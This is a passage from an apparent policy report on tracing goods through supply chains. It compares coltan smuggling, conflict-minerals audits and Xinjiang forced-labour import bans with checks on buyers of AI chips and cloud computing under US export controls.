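Global Witness' *Who buys Rwanda's smuggled coltan?* (2026) follows the ore from there. Global Witness interviewed smugglers and employees, posed as sellers and studied customs data from January 2023 to September 2025. Four traders said that exporters who belonged to ITSCI put the scheme's tags on their Rubaya coltan, which labelled it as Rwandan. One said he could phone the Rwandan mining authorities for as many tags as he needed. Eight smelters, six of them in China, processed most of Rwanda's coltan. All eight passed RMAP audits in 2024 and 2025, and Global Witness believes that at least four had probably processed ore from Rubaya.

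The auditors could have missed this without being careless. Suppose a mine can produce ten tonnes a month, and its owner sells eight tonnes a month, with good papers, to each of three smelters. Each auditor sees eight tonnes from a ten-tonne mine and has no reason to object. Only somebody with all three sets of records can see that at least 14 tonnes came from elsewhere. Auditors usually do not know who else buys from the mine or how much.

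Germany paid for a laboratory method that identifies a mineral's origin from its chemical make-up. It might have settled where the minerals came from, but Rwanda has refused to use it, questioning its reliability. Even the routine tests before export showed a possible sign of foreign ore. Global Witness saw a sample with a tantalum grade of over 41 percent, and Rwandan ore is typically much poorer.

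The reply, ITSCI (2026), makes some good points. The scheme releases tags every two weeks according to what each mine could plausibly produce, so nobody should get an unlimited supply. In 2025 it recorded 184 incidents of implausible quantities or misused tags, 44 of them in its most serious category, and it had suspended four of the exporters that the investigators listed. ITSCI also objects that the investigators did not tie any particular shipment to the financing of armed groups. That is true as far as the public evidence goes, and several traders and smelters deny the allegations on similar grounds. RMI rejects the criticism of its audits as unfounded. It adds that ore can sit in a warehouse for a year or more before a smelter receives it, so an audit may not yet have covered the shipments in question.

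The two sides also disagree about quantities. The UN estimate of 120 tonnes a month implies that 960 tonnes were smuggled from May to December 2024, but exports with ITSCI tags rose by only about 300 tonnes that year, so ITSCI doubts the estimate. Global Witness answers that the Rwandan figures already included much smuggled ore before M23 arrived, so the rise understates the total. Some ore also left without any ITSCI tag. In 2025 other countries recorded imports of 3,264 tonnes of coltan from Rwanda, of which ITSCI traced only 2,038 tonnes. ITSCI cites the gap to show that it no longer dominates the trade, but the gap also means that more than a third of the coltan was sold outside the best-known scheme.

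Exporters could switch schemes. Three that ITSCI suspended turned to a competitor, Better Mining, which denies having tagged any coltan from the conflict. When ITSCI suspended an exporter called Sunrise Metal Company in April 2025, Sunrise's exports stopped, and a new company with the same address began selling to three of its former customers. Neither company answered questions from Global Witness. A suspension that applies only to a named company has little effect on an owner who can register another one.

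The UN experts and the campaigners agree that large quantities of Congolese coltan reached Rwanda. The evidence about tagging at particular exporters is weaker, because most of it comes from anonymous smugglers. But even by ITSCI's account, neither tags nor audits establish that a batch of metal is clean, and ITSCI points out that RMAP's own standard disclaims any such finding. Manufacturers still often treat a passed audit as showing that the metal is clean. In 2025 the EU recognised RMAP under its regulation, so importers can now rely on it to show that they have met their duties.

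### Miners and armed groups

The rule affected Congo before any company had filed a report. From 2010 onwards, buyers expected trouble, and many stopped buying from the region altogether, which was easier than finding out which mines were clean. In September 2010 Congo's president also banned small-scale mining in the three most affected provinces, and the ban lasted until March 2011. Hundreds of thousands of people in the east made a living digging ore by hand. In research published in 2023, the economist Jeffrey Bloem found that the number of workers at tin, tantalum and tungsten mines fell by 42 to 51 percent.

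The most alarming finding is a rise in infant deaths near the affected mines. *Unintended Consequences of Sanctions for Human Rights* (2016), by the economists Parker, Foltz and Elsea, uses a national household survey from 2013 and 2014 to compare children born before and after the law, near the mines and elsewhere. Near the mines, deaths in the first year of life rose from about 60 to 146 per 1,000 births. The survey also gave some indication that mothers there obtained less health care for their babies, which fits with a loss of income. The exact size of the effect is uncertain because the study cannot cleanly separate the American law from the Congolese ban, and few families in the survey lived near the mines. A rise of this kind is plausible, however, where mining had been almost the only source of cash.

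Stoop, Verpoorten and van der Windt (2018), in *More Legislation, More Violence?*, compared conflict events before and after the law in territories with different numbers of mines, using data up to 2015. In a territory with the average number of gold mines, battles became 44 percent more frequent, looting 51 percent and violence against civilians 28 percent. Their explanation, which Parker and Vadheim had put forward in a study of the first two years, is that armed groups lost income at the mines buyers now avoided, then robbed civilians or moved to gold. Gold is easier to smuggle, and most of Congo's gold goes to jewellery markets in the Middle East and Asia, where the SEC rule does not apply.

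GAO ran a similar comparison up to the end of 2022 and found no sign that the rule had reduced violence. The rule was associated with a spread of violence in territories with small gold mines, where the average territory's chance of at least one violent event in a month was 43 to 95 percent higher than before the law.

The SEC's staff objected strongly to this analysis. They argued that the law covered every territory in eastern Congo, so GAO had no true comparison group and had to treat as affected the territories singled out by the mining ban or a State Department map. Violence may have been rising in those places anyway. Recording of violence in mining areas may also have improved once the world began to pay attention. GAO replied that violence had followed similar trends in both groups of territories before 2010, and that studies of different periods agreed about gold. It counted the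 mining ban as one of the law's effects, which is reasonable for judging what happened once Congress acted, but less so for judging what a disclosure rule does on its own.

Some evidence is more favourable to the rule. Baik and colleagues' *The Real Effects of Supply Chain Transparency Regulation* (2024) found that once companies began filing in 2014, conflict became less likely in territories with an average number of small tin, tantalum and tungsten mines, but more likely in those with gold. Another of their analyses linked the rule to less conflict in Congo and its neighbours as a whole. GAO gave that result no weight because the data began after the law and combined the countries. A 2020 study of households near mines with tagging schemes found less interference by undisciplined soldiers, but the households did not feel safer.

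These results conflict less than they seem to. Checks seem to have pushed some armed men away from the three metals that companies could trace, at least until M23 captured Rubaya, but those men could turn to gold, which companies could not trace. There is good evidence that the rule harmed miners in its first years. It is much less certain that the rule made eastern Congo more violent overall, because several large militias grew after 2016 for reasons that had little to do with minerals.

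Opponents of the rule in Washington now use these findings to argue for ending it. A repeal bill, HR 7085 (2026), reached the House of Representatives' calendar in March 2026 and will lapse if it does not become law before the new Congress begins in January 2027. In June the chairman and vice chairman of the House Financial Services Committee (2026) wrote to President Trump that the rule had helped to drive American firms out of the region and left it to China. Ripon Advance's *Hill, Huizenga call on Trump to help reinforce U.S. access* (2026) reports that the law allows the president to revise or waive the requirement on national security grounds. NAM, the manufacturers' association that won the 2014 case, has asked the administration to phase the requirement out. The complaint about lost investment has some basis, since miners lost their work because buyers withdrew. But buyers withdrew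 most in the early years, before tagging and audits were widespread, and ending the reports now would not by itself bring them back.

### The narrow points in AI's supply chain

AI hardware also passes through a few companies before it reaches many. A handful of companies design the advanced chips, a somewhat larger group builds them into servers, and a few very large cloud companies buy many of those servers. The resellers, leasing firms and small data centres further along the chain are far more numerous and often short-lived. The case for checking designers, server makers and large cloud companies first is the same as it was for smelters. A few checks cover most of the trade, and the firms are big enough to employ people who know how to do them.

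The argument is stronger for AI in one respect. The smelters that matter for Rwandan coltan are in China, Kazakhstan and Thailand, beyond the SEC's reach, and some smelters argue that they need not take part in audits because many of their buyers are not covered by the rule. Most of the leading AI chip designers and many of the largest server and cloud companies are American, so the US government can give them orders directly without relying on pressure from customers.

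The weakness of the comparison is that ore is smuggled before it reaches the narrow point in its supply chain, while chips are diverted after it. Smuggled ore still has to go through a smelter before anyone can use it, so the smelter's auditor has a chance to catch it while there is still ore to test. A server works as soon as it arrives and never has to go back to its maker. The server maker's auditor can check the customer's documents, the order and the delivery address, but everything in the warehouse will be in order even if half of last month's machines are on their way to a barred buyer.

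On the other hand, a server maker knows exactly how many machines it built and who ordered each one, whereas a smelter sees only the ore that suppliers bring and has to guess what the mine really produced. Serial numbers also let the maker check again later, by asking a customer to show it a particular server or by noticing when a request to repair that server comes from the wrong country. A check on a server maker is therefore much more useful if it continues after delivery, while most of a smelter audit can be done when the ore comes in.

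A large cloud company is better placed than either of them because it keeps its machines, and in principle the same is true of a small data centre. But if governments check only the large providers, barred customers will have a good reason to move to the small ones, much as armed groups moved to gold.

Checking is also easier at a stage with few firms, but those firms may still be dishonest. Seven exporters handled almost 85 percent of Rwanda's coltan, few enough for one inspector to visit in a fortnight. Global Witness found evidence that at least five of them had bought smuggled ore. In AI, an alleged smuggling scheme involved an executive of the server maker Super Micro. The checks at such a stage therefore need an outsider who does not depend on the firm for fees or business, and a suspension has to apply to the firm's owners as well as its name.

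The main benefit of having few firms may be that someone can combine their records. A reseller could order 400 servers from each of four makers for a data centre that has power for 500. Each order would look reasonable to its maker, just as eight tonnes from a ten-tonne mine looked reasonable to each smelter's auditor, and only the total of 1,600 would show that the reseller had ordered too many. Competing makers may not be free to share their order data, given the antitrust problem that Egan and Heim described for cloud companies, but a regulator that received every maker's sales by final address could make the comparison. Collecting data from a few dozen makers would be a modest task even for an agency as short of staff as BIS, but the check would work only if the addresses were true.

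## Learning how barred parties get through: the Xinjiang supply chains

US customs banned cotton from Xinjiang in January 2021, and in June 2022 the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act (UFLPA) extended the ban to everything from the region. An importer that cannot trace its cotton may lose the shipment, whereas a company that cannot trace its tantalum can say so and go on selling. The bans therefore gave suppliers a much stronger reason to hide where their goods came from, and many found ways to do it. Laboratories, customs officers and researchers at Sheffield Hallam University in England have documented these methods unusually thoroughly, and sellers of chips and computing power can use this record to see which evasions to expect.

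### What an importer has to prove

The Act presumes that goods were made with forced labour if they come wholly or partly from Xinjiang or from a firm on the UFLPA Entity List, though an importer can rebut this presumption (Covington, *DHS Expands UFLPA Entity List Amid Intensifying Enforcement Landscape*, 2026). The UFLPA list covers foreign firms' sales to the United States, unlike the Commerce Entity List, which covers their purchases from it.

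Suppose a shipment of T-shirts arrives from Vietnam and customs suspects that the yarn came from Xinjiang. *New Compliance Tools* (McAllister, Akers and colleagues, 2026) summarises the June 2026 customs guidance on what happens next. The importer gets a detention notice and has 30 days to answer. It can argue that the Act does not apply because no part of the shirts came from Xinjiang or a listed firm. This requires purchase orders, invoices, production records and transport papers for every step from the cotton field to the sewing factory. Or it can accept the link to Xinjiang and try to show that nobody used forced labour. This requires "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard than the more-likely-than-not test of an ordinary civil case. If customs has already established the link, it excludes the shirts at once, and the importer has 180 days to protest.

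Customs is unlikely to accept sworn statements, blacked-out records or untranslated documents, and a gap in one supplier's papers can undermine a whole request for an exception. It is also hard to see how anyone could prove that workers in Xinjiang were free to refuse the work, since the main auditing firms have left the region and workers there cannot safely complain, according to *Laundering Cotton* (Murphy, 2021). Importers therefore have good reason to argue instead that the Act does not apply. Customs does not publish how many releases came from each argument, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026).

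An importer that loses may export the goods instead of destroying them, so shirts that customs turns away in Los Angeles can legally be sold in another country.

### What the Chinese government says

China rejects the premise of the law. After the latest listings in October 2026, its commerce ministry said that "Forced labor does not exist in China" and that people of all ethnic groups in Xinjiang enjoy freedom and equality in employment, according to the state newspaper Global Times (*China opposes US blacklisting of three Chinese firms*, 2026).

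Murphy's evidence to the contrary comes from state media, government directives, company reports and 525 testimonies by victims and their families. In one, Erzhan Qurban said that after nine months in an internment camp he was sent to a glove factory, where he earned 300 yuan (about $44) for 53 days of work. Others describe guarded housing, confiscated documents and threats of internment.

The two sides agree on more than the ministry's statement suggests. Chinese officials openly organise the transfer of "surplus" rural workers to factories and present it as poverty relief. The dispute is about whether the workers could refuse. Outsiders cannot settle it by interviewing them, and the presumption makes the importer bear that uncertainty.

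### What customs has stopped

By McAllister and colleagues' count, customs detained 17,651 shipments under the Act from October 2024 to April 2026 and denied entry to 10,959 of them, or 62 percent. The detained goods were worth $294.8 million, and electronics made up about three fifths of that value.

Older counts are much lower. Troutman Pepper Locke put the number at about 7,325 for all of fiscal year 2025, which ended in September 2025, and at just over 18,000 since the law took effect. CBP, the US customs agency, has since changed its public dashboard to count each import transaction, which probably explains most of the difference.

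The value of the goods is a steadier guide, and it has fallen sharply. Customs stopped about $1.58 billion in 2023 and $1.40 billion in 2024, but only about $183 million in 2025, according to JD Supra's *UFLPA Enforcement*, a legal commentary that cites the Wall Street Journal. Yet even by the old count, the number of shipments rose by more than half in fiscal 2025, so Customs was evidently stopping many more shipments of much lower value. The average shipment was worth about $450,000 in May 2023 and has been worth about $17,000 since October 2024, though the new way of counting accounts for some of that drop.

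The published figures fit two explanations. The law may have worked, since makers of solar panels, which arrive in expensive consignments, set up separate supply lines for the American market. Or officials may have eased enforcement against the largest importers. Democrats in Congress accused the administration of letting the law languish.

Importers also get their goods back less often. They recovered 37.7 percent of the first 4,269 shipments, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Forced Labor Enforcement Efforts Increasing*, but only about 6.5 percent of those stopped in fiscal 2025. Customs may have become better at choosing its targets. But tracing every component of a $17,000 shipment of car parts may well cost more than the parts are worth, so some of the importers who gave up had probably done nothing wrong.

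The UFLPA Entity List had 144 names when President Trump returned to office and now has 190. The administration added 43 on 31 July 2026, the largest expansion yet, according to HSToday's *DHS Adds Companies to the Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act Entity List*. On 28 October it added three affiliated genetics companies, BGI Group, BGI Genomics and MGI Tech. Officials concluded that the three help the Xinjiang government run mass surveillance with genetic data, according to Newsroom America's *DHS Bars Three Chinese Genomics Companies from U.S. Market Over Forced Labor* (2026). They also alleged that the companies either buy materials from Xinjiang or help to move workers, according to Tang (2026), in *US bans imports from 3 Chinese biotech companies over forced labor allegations*. BGI Group says it has never engaged in forced labour. The case is a little odd because the law is about how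 goods are made, and much of the complaint against BGI is about surveillance.

### Seven ways through

**Third countries.** The best-documented route goes through factories outside China. A garment's label names the country where it was sewn, which may not be where the cotton grew. Xinjiang grows about 85 percent of China's cotton, but by 2021 direct shipments of cotton goods from the region to the United States had almost stopped. Murphy and her co-authors used shipping records to trace yarn and fabric from five large Chinese textile companies that had bought Xinjiang cotton. They found 53 manufacturers, in countries such as Indonesia, Sri Lanka and Vietnam, that had bought the yarn or fabric, and 103 well-known brands that bought clothes from those manufacturers.

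One of the five, Jiangsu Lianfa, owned a subsidiary in Aksu, in Xinjiang, that sold yarn to its parent. Lianfa sent three shipments of a fabric that was 59 percent cotton, 39 percent polyester and 2 percent elastane to a Sri Lankan factory, Eam Maliban Textiles, which then shipped trousers of that fabric to Banana Republic. These links do not prove that the trousers contained Xinjiang cotton. Lianfa told the researchers that the cotton and yarn for its exports came mainly from countries such as the United States, India and Brazil. The shipping records came from only 19 countries, which did not include China and account for about 40 percent of the world's shipped merchandise by value.

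The researchers describe the brands as being at high risk, and the caution is justified. Sheffield Hallam later had to correct the list of one supplier's customers in *Tailoring Responsibility*, its report on clothes sold in Europe, and another supplier sued the university for libel over the same report in December 2023. China exported $59.6 billion of raw cotton, yarn and fabric between 2016 and 2019. Six destinations, most of them with large clothing industries, took more than half of it, while the United States took less than 2 percent. Nearly all of these exports could therefore reach American shops only as clothes made in other countries.

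Mills routinely mix cotton from different places. Applied DNA Sciences, an American company that sells tests, and its partner Stratum Reservoir tested 822 cotton products between February 2023 and March 2024 and found Xinjiang cotton in 19 percent of them, according to Fashion Dive, a trade news site. Two thirds of those were blends, most often with Brazilian or American cotton. China was the largest buyer of American cotton in 2023, so a Chinese spinner can easily have both American and Xinjiang cotton in the same warehouse. The Act covers goods made even partly in Xinjiang, so blending does not make a product legal, but a shirt that contains Xinjiang cotton can come with genuine purchase records for American cotton.

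The materials in solar panels and cars mix even more thoroughly. Solar panels need polysilicon, a very pure form of silicon made from a cruder grade. *Over-Exposed* (Crawford and Murphy, 2023) reports that some new polysilicon plants outside Xinjiang probably still use crude silicon from the region. *Driving Force* (2022), another Sheffield Hallam report, found that more than 100 international car and parts makers had some exposure to goods from Xinjiang.

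In 2021 *In Broad Daylight*, Sheffield Hallam's first report on the solar industry, looked at Xinjiang's four large polysilicon makers. All four had taken part in state labour transfers or bought from suppliers that had, and the supply chains of 90 other companies led back to such schemes, according to the *Statement on Evidence of Uyghur Forced Labour in Global Solar Supply Chains* (2021) from IPAC, an international alliance of legislators. Several of the largest panel makers then set up separate supply chains, mostly for the American market, that they said contained nothing from Xinjiang. This was legal and let them keep most of their business unchanged.

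Crawford and Murphy estimated that these lines made up 7 to 14 percent of the Chinese companies' capacity. The companies kept buying from suppliers with links to Xinjiang for the rest of their production. Crawford and Murphy rated 11 of the 16 product lines they assessed as having high or very high exposure to the region. They rated the other five as having no exposure, but could not verify this for any of them. Companies were also disclosing less about their suppliers than before, and some cited Chinese laws on espionage and sanctions as the reason.

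The law did move some production. Xinjiang's share of the world's polysilicon fell from about 45 percent in 2020 to 35 percent in 2022. But the share made elsewhere in China rose from 30 to 54 percent, so most of the growth was still in the country. None of the silicon companies that used labour transfers in 2021 had announced a change in how it recruited workers. An American buyer may be right that no forced labour went into a solar panel from a clean line, while the factory in Xinjiang sells the same amount to customers elsewhere.

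**New names and new owners.** In September 2020 Lianfa's subsidiary in Aksu changed its name to Aksu Tianxiang Home Textile. In August 2020 another of the five companies, Luthai, sold its Xinjiang subsidiary but did not announce that it had stopped buying from it. Neither step proves an intention to hide, since companies rename and sell subsidiaries for many reasons and Murphy found both changes in public sources. But anyone who searched for the old name, or for Luthai's current subsidiaries, would have missed the link. The July 2026 update to the UFLPA Entity List corrected the names of two firms already on it. Nobody has published an estimate of how common such changes are.

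A firm in Xinjiang gains less from changing its name than the Rwandan mineral exporter did, because the presumption covers everything from the region, whoever makes it. A listed firm elsewhere in China gains much more, because the ban applies to it only by name.

**Moving the workers.** The presumption about the region fails when the workers leave it. Chinese officials have sent Uyghurs to factories thousands of kilometres away in eastern China. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a think tank, estimated in *Uyghurs for Sale* (2020) that officials moved more than 80,000 people out of Xinjiang this way between 2017 and 2019. For example, about 600 people from the region, mostly Uyghur women, worked at a factory in Qingdao that made shoes for Nike. Nike later said that the factory no longer employed anyone from Xinjiang.

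The materials in such a shoe may all be lawful, so neither an origin certificate nor a laboratory test would reveal anything. Only the UFLPA Entity List can stop it, provided officials know which factory to put on it. Of the 43 firms added in July 2026, four were listed for taking part in labour transfers and 41 for buying materials from Xinjiang or from state labour schemes, with two in both groups, according to Thomson Reuters' *DHS updates UFLPA Entity List* (2026). Many of the new firms operate outside Xinjiang, according to the Coalition to End Forced Labour in the Uyghur Region's *43 Companies Added to UFLPA Entity List* (2026). Four firms is very few beside 80,000 workers, which suggests that officials find factories using transferred labour much harder to identify than suppliers of raw material.

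**Small parcels.** Until 2025 a parcel worth no more than $800 could enter the United States duty-free with very little paperwork. The ban on Xinjiang goods still applied, but customs officers had far less information to enforce it, and more than a billion such parcels arrived each year. In 2022 Bloomberg ordered two batches of clothes from the online retailer Shein, and a German laboratory found that the cotton came from Xinjiang (*Shein Cotton Clothes Tied To Xinjiang*, 2022). Shein listed some 60,000 cotton items, so two batches cannot show how much of its cotton came from the region. Shein has since become a client of Oritain, a New Zealand company that tests where cotton grew. The United States ended the exemption for parcels from China and Hong Kong in May 2025 and for those from other countries that August.

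The Applied DNA Sciences study found Xinjiang cotton in products whose labels listed a single country of origin. Of those labels, 57 percent listed the United States, 12 percent Brazil, 11 percent other parts of China and 9 percent Australia, according to Just Style's *Xinjiang cotton widespread despite US UFLPA legislation*. Besides hiding the Xinjiang origin, sellers have another reason to claim American cotton, since it can make clothes eligible for lower tariffs.

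A false label does not show who lied, because the sewing factory may have repeated what its fabric supplier said, and the supplier may have repeated what the spinner said. By the time the shirt reaches a brand, every document in the file may repeat the same false statement.

### Testing the fibre

Cotton plants take carbon from the air and hydrogen and oxygen from water. Each element has heavier and lighter forms, called isotopes, whose proportions in the plant vary with the local climate and water. Those proportions stay in the fibre after spinning and sewing, so a laboratory can compare them with samples from known fields. It then judges whether the cotton is "consistent with" Xinjiang. This is slightly weaker evidence than a fingerprint, because fields with similar conditions may produce cotton with similar proportions.

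US customs collected 86 shoes and garments in three rounds between December 2022 and May 2023 and had them tested in this way. The results for 13 of them, or 15 percent, were consistent with an origin in Xinjiang, according to Reuters' *US Customs finds garments made with banned Chinese cotton* (2023). Ten of the 13 came from the 37 items collected in May, and three from the 49 collected earlier. Customs did not say how it chose the items, but it says it concentrates on the riskiest goods, so the true share among all imports may well have been lower. The sample is also small, so even if customs had picked the items at random, the true share could have been between about 9 and 24 percent.

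Applied DNA Sciences' 19 percent figure comes from a larger sample, but that sample includes yarn, fabric and cotton swabs as well as clothes, and some of the products were on sale outside the United States, where Xinjiang cotton may be legal. The company's *CertainT Market Insight 2023-2024 Report* also recommends buying the kind of tests that the company sells.

Oritain, another company that sells tests, checks about 1,000 garments a year from 40 brands (Oritain, 2026). In 2025, 90 percent of the brands had at least one garment consistent with prohibited cotton, up from 64 percent the year before. With 25 garments tested per brand, a small share of positives can produce these figures. If positives were spread evenly, about 9 percent of garments would be enough for 90 percent of brands to have one, and about 4 percent would be enough for 64 percent. If the test wrongly flagged just one garment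 in a hundred, more than a fifth of completely clean brands would still have a hit. The rise is probably real, since the same company ran the same programme in both years, but it is better understood as a doubling from a low level than as a sign that nearly all clothing is tainted.

In the same report, 87 percent of American companies and nearly 94 percent of British ones said that they traced their cotton. They may well have done so, but badly, because most tracing consists of collecting suppliers' documents, which a dishonest spinner can falsify. Isotope tests do not rely on those documents, because the cotton plant fixes its isotopes as it grows and a spinner cannot change them.

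Applied DNA Sciences offers a genetic test that can identify the species of cotton but is much less useful for determining where it was grown, since farmers in many countries grow the same varieties. It also offers a DNA tag, a marker added to the fibre early in the supply chain that a laboratory can look for in the finished garment. A tag can show that a shirt contains the marked cotton, but cannot by itself show that the shirt contains no other cotton. The 19 percent figure came from isotope testing, and the company has not published a comparable figure for DNA.

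A determined supplier can exploit the limits of physical tests. Eric Choy, then the customs official in charge of trade enforcement, told Reuters that a test on yarn does not necessarily represent the shipment that later arrives, since the factory may have used other yarn. For this reason, customs will not release a detained shipment based on an isotope test alone. Fibre tests also cannot show who picked the fibre or sewed the shirt. Nor can customs test everything. It has expanded its capacity at three laboratories but still describes its resources as limited, according to The Seam's *CBP Update Isotopic Testing Guidance*.

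Random tests on finished goods, bought in a shop without warning, avoid the problem of substituted samples. They are also the only evidence here of how much gets through. The number of shipments that customs detains depends on how hard its officers look, so it could fall either because smuggling had stopped or because nobody was checking.

### The same routes for chips, cloud and models

Unlike smuggled cotton or ore, a diverted chip has already left the seller who would want to test it. Testing the product would still help at an inspection. In the Super Micro case, an inspector who only checked serial-number stickers against a list would have found nothing wrong, but one who asked to see the alleged replica servers run would have discovered the deception.

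The Xinjiang law also suggests pairing a rule about places with a list of names, because firms can escape the first by moving and the second by renaming themselves. US chip controls have a similar pair, but the list is currently weak. In 2025 BIS adopted a rule extending its restrictions to firms at least half owned by listed companies, then suspended it as part of a trade truce with China. In November 2026 it prolonged the suspension until 10 January 2027, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2026). Until then, a listed company's unlisted subsidiary may be able to buy chips that its parent cannot.

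The press has reported on several of the other routes. The Wall Street Journal described a student who carried six Nvidia chips from Singapore to China in his luggage, and Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia with suitcases of hard drives to train a model on rented servers there. US officials have investigated Megaspeed, a Singapore company that was once part of a Chinese gaming business, over its purchases of Nvidia chips. In the table, "none" means the route is impossible or pointless for that product, and "no clear case" means the route seems possible but has no good public example.

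| Route for Xinjiang goods | AI chips | Rented computing | Models through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| Processing in third countries | A buyer in one country sends servers on to another | A barred company rents chips abroad, so no chip has to cross the border | Proxies in permitted countries pass on requests |
| Blending | None: each chip keeps its own serial number | A customer sublets part of a cluster that it otherwise uses lawfully | Aggregators combine the requests of many users |
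| A clean line for one market | Replica servers stay behind for inspectors while the real ones leave (alleged in the Super Micro case) | No clear case | No clear case |
| New names and new owners | Unlisted subsidiaries and former affiliates of Chinese companies place the orders | The same firms sign up as cloud customers | A banned user opens an account under another name |
| Moving the workers | None: the barred buyer wants the chips brought to it | Engineers travel to the data centre with their data | None: users can send requests from anywhere |
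| Small parcels | Travellers carry a few chips in their luggage | No clear case | Users spread requests over thousands of accounts |
| False papers | False end-user declarations and copied serial numbers | An intermediary signs the contract and does not name the real user | False identities at sign-up |

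## Checking chip buyers before and after the sale

Every route for smuggling chips into China starts with a seller accepting an order. US law requires a licence for some sales and forbids any sale that the seller knows will break the rules, but it sets no single procedure for checking the buyer before or after delivery. A seller counts as knowing if it is aware of a high probability of a violation or has deliberately avoided finding out. Most of the practical steps for checking buyers come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025). The guidance is voluntary, but a company that ignored it and sold to a smuggler would struggle to persuade a prosecutor that it could not have known.

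### From the name to the parent company

Suppose a Malaysian company founded in 2024 orders 500 servers, each with eight advanced Nvidia chips, for about $150 million. The seller first checks the buyer, its directors, the shipping agent and the delivery address against the US government's Consolidated Screening List, which combines the Commerce Department's Entity List with lists of parties under sanctions and arms-export bans. Addresses matter as much as names because a listed firm can rename itself in a week but may keep its offices. The Bureau of Industry and Security treats it as a red flag if the buyer's address is the same as a listed party's or similar to it.

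The seller then traces the buyer's owners up to the ultimate parent company, because US rules require a licence to sell advanced chips to any company whose head office or ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company itself is. The same goes for Macau and the other countries in Country Group D:5, most of which are under US arms embargoes. If a firm in Shenzhen owns the Malaysian buyer, the sale needs a licence even if the servers never leave Malaysia.

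The test dates from November 2023, but for a year it was unclear whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) was enforcing it. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved it into the AI Diffusion Rule, which required licences for advanced chips worldwide, and in May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. Exporters could not tell whether the older test still applied, according to the law firm note *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements* (2026). On 31 May 2026, BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it had applied all along. BIS's *Frequently Asked Questions about Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements* (2026) added that the test covers servers containing the chips as well as the chips themselves.

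Nobody outside the government seems to know how many chips went to Chinese subsidiaries abroad in the meantime, according to NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*. Data centres that already have the chips may keep using them until further notice if they otherwise follow the rules. This is a large concession, since a chip bought in 2025 could be useful for years.

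The headquarters test closes part of the gap that BIS left when it suspended its rule on firms half owned by listed companies. An unlisted subsidiary of a listed Chinese company still needs a licence for advanced chips if its ultimate parent is in China. The test works less well against a company that has cut its formal ties to a Chinese parent. If the founders of a Chinese firm sell its Singapore branch to a friend with a Singapore address, the new owner's headquarters is in Singapore. To notice the connection, a seller would have to ask where the friend got the money to buy the branch.

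BIS recommends that sellers find out when a buyer was incorporated, since a company set up after the controls began in October 2022 may exist to get around them. It also recommends comparing the English version of the buyer's website with the other versions. If the seller cannot establish where the buyer's ultimate parent is, or the buyer will not say, that is itself a red flag.

Two of BIS's warning signs are much less useful. One applies to customers that had never received advanced chips before October 2022, and the other to customers that had but have bought significantly more since. Together they cover nearly every buyer in a booming market, including most honest ones, so a seller that investigated every flagged buyer equally would have little time for the suspicious ones.

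### Premises, power and contracts

The seller can also check whether the data centre has enough power for the order from Malaysia. Servers of this kind draw roughly 10 kilowatts each, so 500 of them need about 5 megawatts, plus perhaps a third more for cooling. BIS advises sellers to get a written statement from the data centre that it has the infrastructure to run the servers and that the buyer may operate there. It describes a visit by the seller or an independent certified auditor as best practice. Data centres of 10 megawatts or more merit extra scrutiny because they could give Chinese companies access to enough chips to train large models.

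Our imaginary buyer falls below that threshold, and so would each of ten buyers of the same size working for one customer. Statements from the data centre can also be unreliable, because its owner may be part of the scheme. The local electricity company is a better source because it knows what connection the building has and has no stake in the sale.

The seller next asks what the buyer will do with the machines. BIS suggests a form on which the buyer states whether it will use them, keep them in stock, resell them to a named customer, or rent out their computing power. A buyer who plans to rent them out should also declare that it will not let companies headquartered in China and similar countries use them to train models. Small inconsistencies, such as a phone number from a different country than the customer's stated location, are worth following up.

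BIS wants customers to commit in their contracts to follow US export rules and to require the same of anyone who buys from them. A careful seller would add a right to inspect the servers, a duty to report any move, and a right to withhold repairs and software support. But these commitments get weaker with every resale, because the chip designer has no contract with later buyers. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee under oath in December 2026 that diversion probably came from the company's "customer's customer's customer" (Oreskovic, 2026, *DOJ charges three tech executives in Nvidia chip smuggling scheme involving Megaspeed*).

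### Legal sales to China

Since January 2026, sellers have been able to export some advanced chips to China legally, under licences that come with customer checks. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of refusal with case-by-case review of licence applications. The change covers chips with a total processing performance (TPP, the measure of computing power in US export rules) below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second, including Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X.

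The exporter must confirm that the chips are not for military, intelligence or weapons use and that no barred party will get remote access to them. It must obtain a description of the Chinese customer's own KYC procedures and send it to BIS. It must also list any remote users it knows of who are in, or have their headquarters in, China, Russia, Iran or five other countries. The buyer may pass on a model trained on the chips only to parties mentioned in the licence. For each product, such as the H200, the total computing power shipped to China may not exceed half of what customers in the United States have received since the product went on sale.

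An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from every shipment to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the application says. The test doesn't cover who will use the chips, so BIS relies on the exporter for that information, and the exporter relies on the Chinese customer. BIS says it will routinely confirm parts of what exporters certify, but its officers need the Chinese government's cooperation to visit a data centre in China.

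Oddly, under the policy, a Chinese company that applies for H200s for its data centre in Shanghai gets a case-by-case review, but BIS still presumes a refusal if the same chips are for the company's subsidiary in Singapore. BIS probably wants control over the route. Chips that go directly from the United States pass through the laboratory and appear on a licence, whereas chips in Singapore could end up with anyone. The policy does give Chinese companies a lawful alternative to smuggling, but only for chips that are no longer the best available.

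### The order that reached Huawei

All these checks are meant for buyers of finished chips. A chip designer can also send its design to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for others, and the foundry then has to work out whether the customer is really the designer. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, got this wrong. In October 2024 the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart an AI processor from Huawei, which has been on the Commerce Entity List since 2019, and found a chip made by TSMC.

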